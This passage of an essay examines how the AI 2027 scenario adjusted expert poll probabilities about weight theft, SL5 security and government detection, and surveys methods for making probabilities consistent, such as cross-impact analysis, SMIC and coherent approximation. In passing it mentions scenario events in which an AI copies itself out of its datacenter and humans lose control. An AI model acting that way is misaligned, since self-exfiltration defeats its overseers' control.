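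There is no comparable public record for the security forecast. The team's drafts could show whether the discovery scene came before the January poll, and Habryka has mentioned about ten versions with comments. But the drafts wouldn't show what caused the authors' beliefs. Habryka suspects that any of them who disagree with him are mistaken about where their own views came from, which could be true even if they answer honestly.

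### Setting parameters by hand

The longest critique of the numbers came from a computational physicist, writing as titotal, who went through the timelines supplement's code in 2025. The simpler of the supplement's two models extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland gave 45% weight to a curve on which the horizon doubles at a steady pace and another 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

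titotal objected that the second curve largely fixes the answer in advance. If the first doubling takes T months, all later doublings together, however many there are, fit into a limited period:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, the supplement's central value, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Someone who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still got a median of 2035 for a superhuman programmer. The 10% figure was a choice, and the original model included no uncertainty about it. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data. Under AI 2027's definitions of a superhuman programmer, these curves gave dates ranging from less than a year away to never.

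The other complaint concerned the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and it closely resembles the case of the polls. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The simulation did not use that result. It used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves:

| Source of the date | 80% interval for AI matching the best human on RE-Bench |
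|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's entry | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's entry | September 2025 to January 2031 |

A table in the write-up listed the entered dates, but titotal argued that the text led readers to think the curve had produced them. Lifland agreed the text should have been clearer.

Lifland did not agree that the adjustment was wrong. He strongly favors using intuition to correct quantitative models, because many factors that matter for AI progress have no data yet and he would rather guess at their effect than leave them out. In a good example from RE-Bench, the forecasters had set the curve's ceiling by hand, and when titotal let the data determine it, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached its maximum score. Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions to the same tasks score 1.0. Judgment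 clearly improves on the calculation here, because the curve fit does not include the reference scores.

The 10% is harder to defend this way. Lifland argues that someone who can complete a hundred-year task needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. This supports some acceleration but doesn't establish how much. He conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, and that he had probably tuned the parameters to his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. He also accepted that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecast. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

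Lifland has since described a partial safeguard. Before setting the strength of the acceleration, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, "blinded" to what his estimates implied for that parameter. He fitted the curve afterward. This makes it harder to choose a value because of the date it produces, although he still knew the story and his own earlier forecasts. Dean could have done something similar by asking someone who had not read the plot how much the chance of detecting a theft should rise with faster AI progress.

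Not every adjustment favored the story. The two timelines models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Lifland set his own at 2030, partly because he thought the models might be missing something. His later date suggests he wasn't only trying to protect the plot.

### AI 2040 and an openly stated condition

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, open up their AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this policy, Plan A, but doesn't expect governments to carry it out. It says "the *subsequent effects depicted* are predictions". Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, called it a wish list. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in the launch post that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without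 the deal.

Everything after the deal is thus openly conditional on it. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates put the chance that such a plan happens and avoids catastrophe between 0.05 × 0.85 and 0.20 × 0.85, or roughly 4% to 17%. Readers can't do a similar calculation for Dean's forecast, because it omits the probability of the story's fast progress and, in most cases, the adjusted poll number.

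Keeping the two numbers separate also makes them easier to revise. According to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. He could do so without changing the story, which assumes adoption however likely it is. In AI 2027, the pace of progress was both a plot assumption and a forecast, so when the team changed their minds about it, they had to either rewrite the story or explain why it no longer matched their forecast.

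The split also has drawbacks. People who recommend a policy have a motive to predict that it will turn out well. The group tries to counter this by working out the plan's consequences in detail, because it thinks most proposals look worse once someone has to write a plausible story in which they succeed. In *Plan A*'s list of suggested further work, Larsen (2026) asks other people to write competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. Predictions about a recommended plan are also harder to test. Anyone can compare AI 2027 with actual events, but if governments never make the deal, nobody will learn whether the group was right about its effects.

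## What probability theory permits when a poll number is moved

A poll gives P(A), the probability of some event A across all the futures the respondents had in mind. A scenario writer needs P(A | S), the probability of A if the scenario's assumptions S hold. The two are equal only if S makes no difference to the probability of A, so even a writer who copies the poll result into the story unchanged is assuming that it makes none.

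Leaving a poll number unchanged implies that the scenario's events don't affect it, which is hard to believe for many of the numbers in AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. For example, respondents gave a 41.5% chance that a cluster the size of Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. They had to allow for futures in which AI progress stalls, where companies have little reason to spend billions on protecting their weights from foreign intelligence services and the government has little reason to help. AI 2027 instead describes a future in which AI climbs from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027. Keeping the 41.5% would mean assuming that this change has no effect on security.

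The direction of the effect still needs an argument, because fast progress also works against security. Dean expects leading American companies to give employees broad access to the weights until 2026, because they gain more from it than they would from locking the weights away. A closer race could make them more inclined to keep access broad. Attackers also get better tools, so a defense that would stop a state in 2027 if progress were slow might fail if it were fast. An increase still seems the better guess, mostly because SL5 probably requires government help, and the story includes a lot of it.

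### The number outside the scenario

The law of total probability, which gave the chance of a late train in the snow example, connects the two figures:

P(A) = P(S) × P(A | S) + P(not S) × P(A | not S)

Suppose a forecaster accepts the poll result, picks a number for the story and puts a probability on S. The number for all other futures then follows:

P(A | not S) = (P(A) − P(S) × P(A | S)) / P(not S)

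Dean published no probability for the SL5 entry, so suppose the adjustment went as far as 80%. For P(S), Alexander's description of AI 2027 in Astral Codex Ten as an 80th percentile fast scenario suggests about 0.2, since it leaves a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. The calculation is then

(0.415 − 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8 ≈ 0.32

Someone who believes all three numbers must think SL5 has a 32% chance if the scenario's assumptions fail. That is a reasonable thing to think. But if the scenario has a probability of 0.5, the result is

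(0.415 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.03

SL5 would then have to be almost impossible even if 2027 went only slightly slower than in the story. Hardly anyone would defend that, so either the 80% is too high or the forecaster doesn't accept the 41.5%.

Because the number outside the scenario can't fall below zero, the number inside has a ceiling of P(A) / P(S). The table shows how this works for a polled figure of 41.5%:

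| P(S) | Highest possible P(A given S) | Chance outside S if it is 50% inside | Chance outside S if it is 80% inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 41% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 39% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 33% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 22% | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 46% | Impossible | Impossible |

Authors have the most freedom to move a polled number when their scenario is unlikely. A forecaster who gives the scenario a 20% chance could treat SL5 as certain within it and still give SL5 a 27% chance if the scenario doesn't happen. Someone who is 90% sure of the scenario can't raise the polled figure even to 50%, because the respondents' answer would already be almost entirely about that scenario. *AI 2027* was in the part of the table that allows more adjustment, because the medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* imply that Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave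 less than even odds to AGI by the end of 2027.

Reading the entry as a median makes the figure inside the scenario 50% instead of 80%. With P(S) = 0.2, that requires a chance of only 39% in other futures, 11 points lower. The SL5 adjustment easily passes this test.

Running the inference backward gives another way to see whether an adjustment is too large. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the scenario given the event is

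P(S | A) = P(S) × P(A | S) / P(A)

If the respondents learned in January 2028 that a large cluster had met SL5, and nothing else about the previous year, their belief in the scenario should rise. With a P(S) of 0.2 and an 80% probability of SL5 inside the scenario, it should rise from 20% to 39%. With a P(S) of 0.5, it should rise from 50% to 96%. One fact about datacenter security would then be near proof that AI had advanced at the pace of AI 2027, which is absurd because a determined government could secure a datacenter for many other reasons.

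The correct size of an adjustment comes from the same law. Rearranged, it gives

P(A | S) − P(A) = P(not S) × (P(A | S) − P(A | not S))

The increase should equal the difference the scenario makes, multiplied by the chance respondents gave to the scenario not happening. Suppose SL5 is 20 points more likely if the scenario happens than if it doesn't. The right increase is then 16 points if respondents gave the scenario a 20% chance, and 4 points if they gave it 80%.

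All of these probabilities have to come from the same people, but the 41.5% came from ten workshop participants and the 0.2 from one of AI 2027's authors. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought the scenario was. Averaging can also break the ceiling, even when each expert's answers are consistent. Suppose one expert gives the scenario a 90% chance and SL5 a 40% chance within it, another gives the scenario 10% and SL5 100% within it, and both think SL5 is impossible otherwise. Their average P(S) is 50% and their average P(A) is 23%, so the ceiling is 46%, but their average P(A | S) is 70%. The ceiling is exact for one person's beliefs but only a guide for a poll average, unless someone combines the answers by a method that keeps them coherent.

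The assumptions in S must also leave out the event itself. The complete plot of AI 2027 includes WSL5 in December 2027, so the probability of WSL5 given the complete plot is trivially 100%. Dean's footnote avoids this problem by appealing only to faster AI progress and earlier government involvement. But "faster" could still mean a wide range of speeds. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than in their story. Adding assumptions also lowers P(S). If fast progress has a 20% chance and heavy government involvement follows in 60% of those cases, the chance of both is 12%.

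### Conditioning and disagreement

Conditioning on a scenario doesn't change the experts' beliefs. A forecaster asked whether a large cluster will meet SL5 before 2028 should still answer 41.5%, and should use the higher number only for readers who have accepted the story's assumptions. Giving the higher number as an unconditional prediction means disagreeing with the experts, and citing the story can't justify that.

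The disagreement may be about AI or about security. Take the version in which SL5 has an 80% chance inside the scenario and 32% outside. Someone who accepts both figures but gives the scenario 70% instead of 20% arrives at

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.66

This person needs evidence about the pace of AI progress and the government's likely behavior, but doesn't need new evidence about locks and networks. Someone who instead thinks the respondents underrate defenders needs evidence about security, such as a report that a company hardened a datacenter faster than anyone expected.

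Dean justifies both increases by what happens "in our scenario", which implies that he is conditioning on the story. But the main text of the security forecast says "we expect" the government to find out about the theft within a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present the whole story as an attempt at accurate prediction. Many readers will therefore take the entry as a forecast of what the government will do if a state steals the weights in 2027. Conditioning on the story can't support that reading, because if Dean accepted the respondents' estimate, the forecast for such a theft without the story's other details was still 46.9%, slightly less likely than not.

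Dean could reasonably have disagreed, since security professionals have no special ability to predict AI progress. A forecaster could sensibly take P(A | S) and P(A | not S) from them and P(S) from people who follow AI closely. The overall forecast would then change with news about AI. For example, the AI Futures Project judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. If such news led someone to double P(S) to 0.4, the overall chance of SL5 would rise from 41.5% to 51%, while P(A | S) and P(A | not S) would stay at 80% and 32%. Nobody can do this calculation with the real answers, because the January poll did not collect the two conditional probabilities.

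### Conditions already in the question

The detection question assumed a theft in 2027, so part of the story is already in its 46.9%.

A theft in 2027 is more likely in a world where AI is advancing quickly, because the weights are worth more. Suppose the scenario has a 20% chance, and that a state steals the weights in 60% of the futures that fit the scenario and 20% of the others. Among the futures with a theft, those that fit the scenario make up

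(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

A respondent who thought this through would have given the scenario more than twice its usual 20% weight before answering. If the scenario's assumptions add 20 points to the chance of detection, the correct increase is then about 11 points. A forecaster who forgot that the question mentioned a theft would use the 20% weight and add 16 points, which is about five too many because it counts the same consideration twice.

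Ten busy people on a video call may not have reasoned so carefully. Some probably imagined a theft from the companies they knew in January 2025. A larger increase would be right for them, but this is a guess about how they read the question, which follow-up questions could have checked.

Dean did not adjust the 32.8% chance that the government would get security to SL5 within six months of discovering a theft, although the same assumptions of fast progress and an alert government ought to speed up that work too. The wording of the questions could explain the difference. The SL5 question already described most of the story's situation, since respondents had to suppose that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench and that the government knew it. The detection question specified only a theft and a year. Dean doesn't offer this explanation, and a reader could also suspect that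 12 months simply fitted the plot.

The scenario gives a better reason to expect quick detection than the one in the footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the theft as a set of "smash and grab" operations against about 25 servers, with the active part taking less than two hours. The attackers disguise the transfers or disable live monitoring, but they don't expect to stay hidden for long. As early as mid-2026, China's leaders assume that OpenBrain will notice a theft and that they may get only one chance. A respondent who had pictured a quiet operation lasting months would surely have raised the 46.9% after learning this. But the increase would depend on the method of theft that Kokotajlo and colleagues chose, so it wouldn't carry over to a forecast about thefts in general.

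### Government involvement and the discovery of the theft

Dean uses the discovery of the theft to explain government involvement, and government involvement to predict the discovery. Arguing in both directions can be valid. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) distinguishes between predictive inference, which goes from cause to effect, and diagnostic inference, which goes from effect to cause. A cat is a reason to expect paw prints on the furniture, and paw prints are evidence of a cat. Similarly, someone who learned that the military was guarding OpenBrain at the end of 2027 could properly infer that an earlier theft had probably been discovered.

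The mistake is to let each raise the other. Suppose that after a theft the government gets heavily involved 90% of the time if it finds out within a month and 20% of the time if it doesn't. With a 46.9% chance of discovery, the chance of heavy involvement is 53%. Someone who takes heavy involvement as given can infer that discovery was 80% likely:

(0.469 × 0.9) / (0.469 × 0.9 + 0.531 × 0.2) ≈ 0.80

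The 80% is correct for stories that assume heavy involvement. But if the forecaster now uses it as the plain chance of discovery, the chance of heavy involvement rises to 76%. If the forecaster then assumes heavy involvement again, the chance of discovery rises to 95%. These two rounds have raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 95% without any new evidence about China, OpenBrain or the White House.

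Splitting government involvement into an early and a late stage removes the circularity. Early involvement can make discovery more likely, and discovery can lead to heavier involvement later. The plot includes both stages. Briefings and extra security requirements come before the theft, and military and intelligence staff join the security team only after it.

The argument is logically valid, but the company's own monitor detects the theft, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the extra requirements "come too late". Early contact with officials mainly affects whether the company reports the theft. OpenBrain wants good relations with the executive branch, which it sees as basically the only actor that can stop it, and fears the government would find out anyway.

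As a rough calculation, suppose the company has a 55% chance of noticing a theft within a month and an 80% chance of promptly reporting it, and that the government's own spies add another 3 points. The total chance of discovery is then 47%, close to the poll result. If closer ties raise the chance of a report to 95%, the total becomes 55%, and even a company that always reported would raise it only to 58%. On these numbers, the early stage justifies the slight increase Dean describes, which is enough to make discovery more likely than not. It would not justify treating discovery as a safe assumption for the rest of the plot.

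### The probability of a whole path

After all the adjustments, a scenario writer still has to pick one outcome at each step. A story's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its events. With five steps, each 60% likely given the ones before it, the result is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If a story has five steps, each 60% likely given the earlier ones, it has a 92% chance of failing at some step, even though each step is more likely than not. If the steps are only that likely because the author has assumed a scenario with a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.08, or under 2%. Small upward adjustments also compound. Raising each of the five steps from 55% to 60% raises the probability of the complete story from 5% to 8%, making it about one and a half times as likely.

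Multiplying can also make a scenario look too unlikely if the numbers aren't conditional on the earlier steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to less than 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chances at the fifth and sixth should have been higher. The steps in AI 2027 may depend on one another in the same way. A government that discovers a theft, takes it seriously and sends in the military will probably also pay for better security. If five such steps are each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the joint probability is 59%. Multiplying Dean's poll results together therefore doesn't show that the plot is very unlikely.

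Even a correct joint probability for a story is a poor guide to how likely any single event in it is. Henrion and Druzdzel describe a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to a cat. The most probable story, at 48%, is that there is a cat and he has no cold. A cold without a cat has 47%, and a small remainder includes both. All the stories with a cold add up to 52%, so the man probably has a cold, although the most probable story has none. They warn that ignoring a likely scenario can lead to severe biases, and a scenario forecast with one main line ignores every other scenario.

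Choosing the most likely next step each time may not produce the most likely path. If one possible first step has a 60% chance and leads to ten equally likely outcomes, and the other has a 40% chance and leads to only one, a writer who chooses the first ends up with a story that has a 6% probability, while the alternative has a 40% probability.

Later entries also assume that earlier estimates came true. Dean lowered the chance that DeepCent's AI would copy itself out of its datacenter from 50% to 10%, because WSL5 would be in place by then. The 10% is a fair estimate if WSL5 is in place. But if DeepCent has only an even chance of reaching WSL5 in time, and the chance without it is still 50%, the overall chance is 30%, three times the published figure.

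### Rare shocks and a story that is too smooth

The same procedure removes rare events almost entirely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of some "super crazy thing" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. Over two years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

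The history with no shocks is still the most probable one, at 48%. A history with a single shock in a particular month, such as the fourteenth, has a probability of only 1.5%. The writer can therefore defend leaving a shock out of each month taken separately, and still probably be wrong about the two years as a whole. Over the 33 months from AI 2027's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one shock is 63%.

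Lifland calls a list of the most likely events at each point "a bit degenerate". The team tried to some extent to avoid writing one, but he thinks they probably didn't go far enough: "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening." He also sees a drawback to including such events, because any particular one is very unlikely and gives critics something to attack.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had made the same complaint when the scenario came out. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms called it "unrealistically smooth" and listed events that could disrupt it, including a major terrorist attack, a war started by a superpower, and drastic regulation by Congress. Harms accepted that adding a few such events would make the story's weirdness more realistic but its particulars less so.

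Harms also argued that leaving out shocks makes a story too fast on average, because a hardware breakthrough can bring AI forward somewhat, but strict regulation or a collapse of civilization can delay it far more. Harms used this to explain how the most likely story could have humans losing control at the end of 2027 while the median was around 2030 or 2031. The argument seems right for dates, since delays have no upper limit. It is less obvious for security, because a terrorist attack or a war scare might get a datacenter to SL5 sooner. AI 2027 includes a few shocks, such as the theft and a whistleblower's leak in October 2027, and both increase the government's involvement.

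Poll respondents have to allow for shocks, which a smooth story mostly leaves out. Suppose the chance of SL5 before 2028 is 60% if the two years pass without a major disruption and 25% if they don't. With the 52% chance of a shock, the overall figure is about 42%, almost exactly what the poll found. If a writer raises it to 60% to fit a smooth story, all of the increase in this example comes from leaving out wars and crashes, though the writer might attribute it to fast AI progress. The 60% is a legitimate conditional probability only if the stated assumptions include "and nothing goes badly wrong elsewhere".

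Lifland answers the general complaint by saying that adding detail makes a forecast more useful but less likely to be true. The team made itself choose specific goals for the AI in the story even though it gave that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. On the most important points, such as misalignment and government involvement, it tried to write what it thought most likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They say that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. Alexander hoped that a concrete scenario would at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

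There is some evidence that this works. According to AXRP, the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment (giving AI the intended goals) takes longer than two or three months, but they had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Someone writing only in general terms could easily have promised a longer pause without noticing this difficulty.

This is a good defense of writing a detailed story that will probably not come true, but not of adjusting the numbers to fit it. A war game about Taiwan is useful even if an invasion is unlikely. Similarly, AI 2027 could have kept the probability that the theft is discovered at 46.9%, told readers that the story follows the slightly less likely branch, and been just as useful as an exercise.

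### Checks for an adjusted number

A reader who finds an adjusted poll number in a scenario can test it with a calculator and a few questions:

1. What exactly did the experts answer? Without the original figure and the wording of the question, the other checks are impossible.
2. Can the author state the assumptions in a sentence that mentions neither the event nor anything the event helps to cause? For the discovery of the theft, military staff on OpenBrain's security team fail this test and the earlier Pentagon contract passes.
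3. Which of those assumptions did the question already contain? They can't justify a further change, unless there is evidence that respondents ignored them.
4. What does the adjustment imply about all the other futures? The reader can try several values of P(S), beginning with the author's own, and see whether any expert would defend the result. A number that the author has lowered has a floor of 1 − (1 − P(A)) / P(S) instead of a ceiling.
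5. What is the author's forecast for someone who doesn't accept the assumptions? If it differs from the poll, the author disagrees with the experts and should say what they got wrong.
6. Did the same assumption move every number it affects, including those that would make the plot harder to write? An author who raises the chance of good security because AI is advancing quickly should also say how much better the attackers have become.
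7. Which later entries treat the adjusted outcome as settled? If it has a 55% chance, anything in the story that can't happen without it has at most a 55% chance as well.

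## Calculated methods for making expert probabilities consistent

A forecaster who changes one polled number by hand may forget the others that depend on it. For example, if fast AI progress raises the chance that a large cluster meets SL5, the chance that attackers get in should change too. Since the 1960s, forecasters have developed methods that revise a whole set of expert probabilities at once by a fixed rule. Anyone who has the experts' answers can repeat the calculation and see what it changed.

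### Cross-impact analysis

The oldest of these methods began as a game called Future, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed for Kaiser Aluminum in the mid-1960s as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. The events that had happened by the end of the game made up a scenario.

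In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) describes the computer version of the method that he and his colleague Hayward wrote in 1968. Experts give each event a probability and judge how strongly it would help or hinder every other event. The program picks an event at random, draws a random number to determine whether it happens, and uses the experts' judgments to adjust the probabilities of the other events. It repeats these steps until every event has an outcome, then starts a new round. After many rounds, an event's revised probability is the share of rounds in which it happened.

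The 1968 program changed a probability P by the rule

new P = P + s × P × (1 − P)

where s runs from −1 for the strongest hindrance to 1 for the strongest help. Under this rule no single event could raise another's chance from 20% to more than 36%. Later versions multiply the odds, P / (1 − P), instead. If one event raises another from 25% to 60%, its odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. The same factor would take an event from 50% to 82%.

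The simulation can introduce new inconsistencies. In Gordon's illustration for the chemical industry, declining returns on conventional research have a 20% chance, which falls to 5% if much of the research moves to computers. When Gordon makes the move to computers certain and reruns the program, declining returns come out at 13%. This is likely because the program settles events in random order. In about half of the rounds, it settles declining returns before the move to computers, so the result is about halfway between 5% and 20%. A scenario writer who treated the 13% as a conditional probability would contradict the 5% used as input.

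The results also depend on what the experts meant. An expert who gives an event a 40% chance may be judging it in isolation, or may already have allowed for all the other events on the list. If the expert judged it in isolation, the program adds the effects of the other events. If the expert already allowed for them, the program should return roughly the same numbers, and a large change indicates that the answers conflict. The same ambiguity affects Dean's adjustments, because some respondents may already have allowed for fast AI progress.

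Some conflicts show up without any simulation. If one event has a 50% chance and another 60%, the chance of the first given the second has to be between 17% and 83%. The same limits apply to a scenario writer. If an expert's answer falls outside them, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which one to change. Gordon leaves that choice to the participants and counts what they learn from it among the method's main benefits.

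In 1972, Murray Turoff turned the output into stories by including only the events with a probability of at least 50%. An event close to that cutoff, such as the discovery of the theft in AI 2027, could then enter or leave the story after a small revision to its probability.

### SMIC and the smallest correction

Duperrin and Godet (1974), of the French Atomic Energy Commission, complained in *Prospective des systèmes* that analysts could get a different result from the same example with each formula they tried. Many of those results broke the rules of probability. Duperrin and Godet's replacement method, SMIC, starts with experts' estimates of the probability of each event, and of its probability if each other event does and does not happen. A scenario is a complete list of which events happen and which don't, so two events make four scenarios. Analysts then look for the scenario probabilities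 that come closest to the experts' estimates. If the scenario probabilities are never negative and add up to 100%, every probability calculated from them obeys the rules.

Suppose an expert answers questions about whether the government works closely with an AI company before a theft ("involved") and whether the government learns of the theft within a month ("discovery").

| Probability | Expert's answer | SMIC correction | Correction that keeps the cause-to-effect answers |
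|---|---|---|---|
| Involved | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Discovery | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| Discovery, if involved | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Discovery, if not involved | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Involved, if discovery | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| Involved, if no discovery | 50% | 50% | 36% |

The expert's answers conflict. The chance that both events happen is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% by one route and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% by the other. The remaining answers give a 30% chance of involvement alone and a 15% chance of discovery alone. SMIC picks the scenario probabilities that make this sum as small as possible:

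(0.30 − both)² + (0.20 − both)² + (0.30 − involved only)² + (0.15 − discovery only)²

The best choice for "both" is 25%, halfway between the two conflicting values. The other two terms can be zero, which leaves 30% for neither event. Dividing these out gives the SMIC column of the table.

This correction is the smallest only by SMIC's own measure, which compares the chances of combinations rather than the answers themselves. An analyst could reasonably object that it takes 15 points off the chance of discovery with an involved government. Duperrin and Godet warn that people estimate an effect from its cause more reliably than a cause from its effect. When asked how likely rain is if umbrellas are open, people tend to answer how likely open umbrellas are if it rains. Duperrin and Godet suggest weighting answers by reliability. An analyst who trusts only the cause-to-effect answers gets the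 last column, where discovery has a 45% chance instead of 40%. That 5-point difference is larger than the 3.1 points between Dean's poll result and even odds.

Another common contradiction comes from the order of events. Duperrin and Godet imagine experts judging an ecological catastrophe and a draconian environmental law. A technocrat thinks only a catastrophe would get the law passed, so the catastrophe makes the law more likely. An ecologist thinks the law would pass in time to make a catastrophe less likely. Each view makes sense, but one expert can't hold both about the same two undated events, because if a catastrophe makes the law more likely, the law's passage must also be evidence of a catastrophe. SMIC would remove the contradiction by choosing probabilities between the two views. It would be better to date the events and list an early law and a late law separately. Government involvement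 before a theft and involvement after it should also be listed separately.

Duperrin and Godet tested SMIC on three events that might happen by 1990: river water above 30 °C, 75% of French electricity from nuclear power, and a march of 200,000 people against nuclear plants. In one round, the experts answered slowly and tried to be consistent. SMIC barely changed their individual probabilities, from 70%, 40% and 20% to 66%, 39% and 19%. But it raised the chance of reaching 75% nuclear power given a march from 30% to 65%, so even careful answers about only three events had contained a large error.

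In an earlier round, the experts put the chance that none of the three events would happen at 10%. When Duperrin and Godet reran the calculation with 5%, the probabilities of all single events and pairs stayed the same, but the most probable scenario changed from nuclear power with a march (20%) to nuclear power without one (22%). This matters to anyone who wants to write a story from the output, because answers about pairs don't determine the probability of a whole story. Ten events produce 1,024 possible scenarios, but there are only 55 probabilities for single events and pairs. Duperrin and Godet found that with four or more events, many sets of scenario probabilities fit the answers equally well.

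### Coherent approximation and accuracy

People rarely repair such contradictions themselves. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people three questions in April 2019, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a probability directly, then estimated her chance of success and the lowest chance at which she would go ahead. Anyone who put her chance of success above that minimum should have thought she would probably act, and anyone who put it below should have thought she probably would not. About 30% of the direct answers (86 of 288) failed this test. When allowed to revise, participants fixed about 11 of those but made about 7 passing answers fail. The test assumes that politicians act whenever success is likely enough, so a few of the failures may reflect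 reasonable doubts about that assumption.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a general method, called coherent approximation, in *Aggregating Disparate Estimates of Chance* (2006). It takes any set of stated probabilities, including those for combinations such as "A and B" or "A but not B", and finds the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. The usual measure of distance is the sum of the squared changes. The probabilities can come from several people, who need not all answer the same questions.

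Suppose someone gives event B a 40% chance and "A and B" a 50% chance, which is impossible, because B happens whenever both do. If A itself is likely enough, the nearest coherent answer is 45% for each. The squared errors, added over the two forecasts, are:

| What happens | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| B without A | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| B doesn't happen | 0.410 | 0.405 |

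The corrected forecasts are provably more accurate whatever happens. The coherent forecasts form a convex set that contains every possible outcome, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point in this set brings it closer to every point in the set. The total squared error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes, which here is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

That guaranteed gain is tiny and applies only to the total. If both events happen, the forecast for "A and B" is worse than before, because it dropped from 50% to 45%. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent and badly wrong, for example by giving a 99% chance to something that doesn't happen and 1% to its opposite.

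Later tests found larger gains, but they combined coherence adjustments with other methods. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They beat simple averaging by restoring coherence and giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent or closer to the group's. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters extra questions to measure their coherence, and improved on the simple average by up to 30%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave intelligence analysts a constructed problem with a known answer. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Much of the benefit probably comes from averaging and from using incoherent answers to identify careless forecasters.

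These methods would not have changed the numbers in AI 2027's January poll. The probabilities for detecting a theft, a six-month push to SL5 and a secure cluster before 2028 don't contradict one another, so the nearest coherent set is the original one.

### Bayesian reconciliation in the Delphi method

In the probabilistic Delphi method, experts separately give answers with reasons, read one another's anonymous responses, and revise their answers over two or three rounds. The organisers usually average the final answers with equal weights. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, object that the average is nobody's actual belief. Averaging also treats experts who relied on the same evidence as if each had added something new.

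In their alternative, a named decision maker states a probability distribution before seeing the experts' answers, then treats those answers as data and updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. The model groups experts by the reasons they gave and treats answers within a group as more closely related than answers from different groups.

Suppose seven experts rely on one report and answer 60%, while three rely on another and answer 20%. The plain average is 48%. If the experts added nothing to the reports, there would be only two opinions, with an average of 40%. If the decision maker starts without a strong view, the model gives a result between 40% and 48%, depending on how much each expert seems to have contributed independently. Nobody can apply the model to the January poll, because Dean published neither the individual answers nor the reasons behind them.

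Wilson and colleagues tested their model for continuous quantities on 45 earlier studies. By a standard measure of accuracy, it did better than the individual experts, equal weighting, and a well-known method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. They demonstrated a separate model for one-off events, the kind in AI 2027, but only on a single case, whether a pump would fail during a flash flood. The evidence for better accuracy is therefore weaker for one-off events.

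A scenario author could take the role of decision maker. Any belief in fast progress would then be part of the starting distribution, where readers could see it and replace it with their own. The calculation would give the same result whether that belief came from evidence or from months of work on a plot.

### Cross-impact balances

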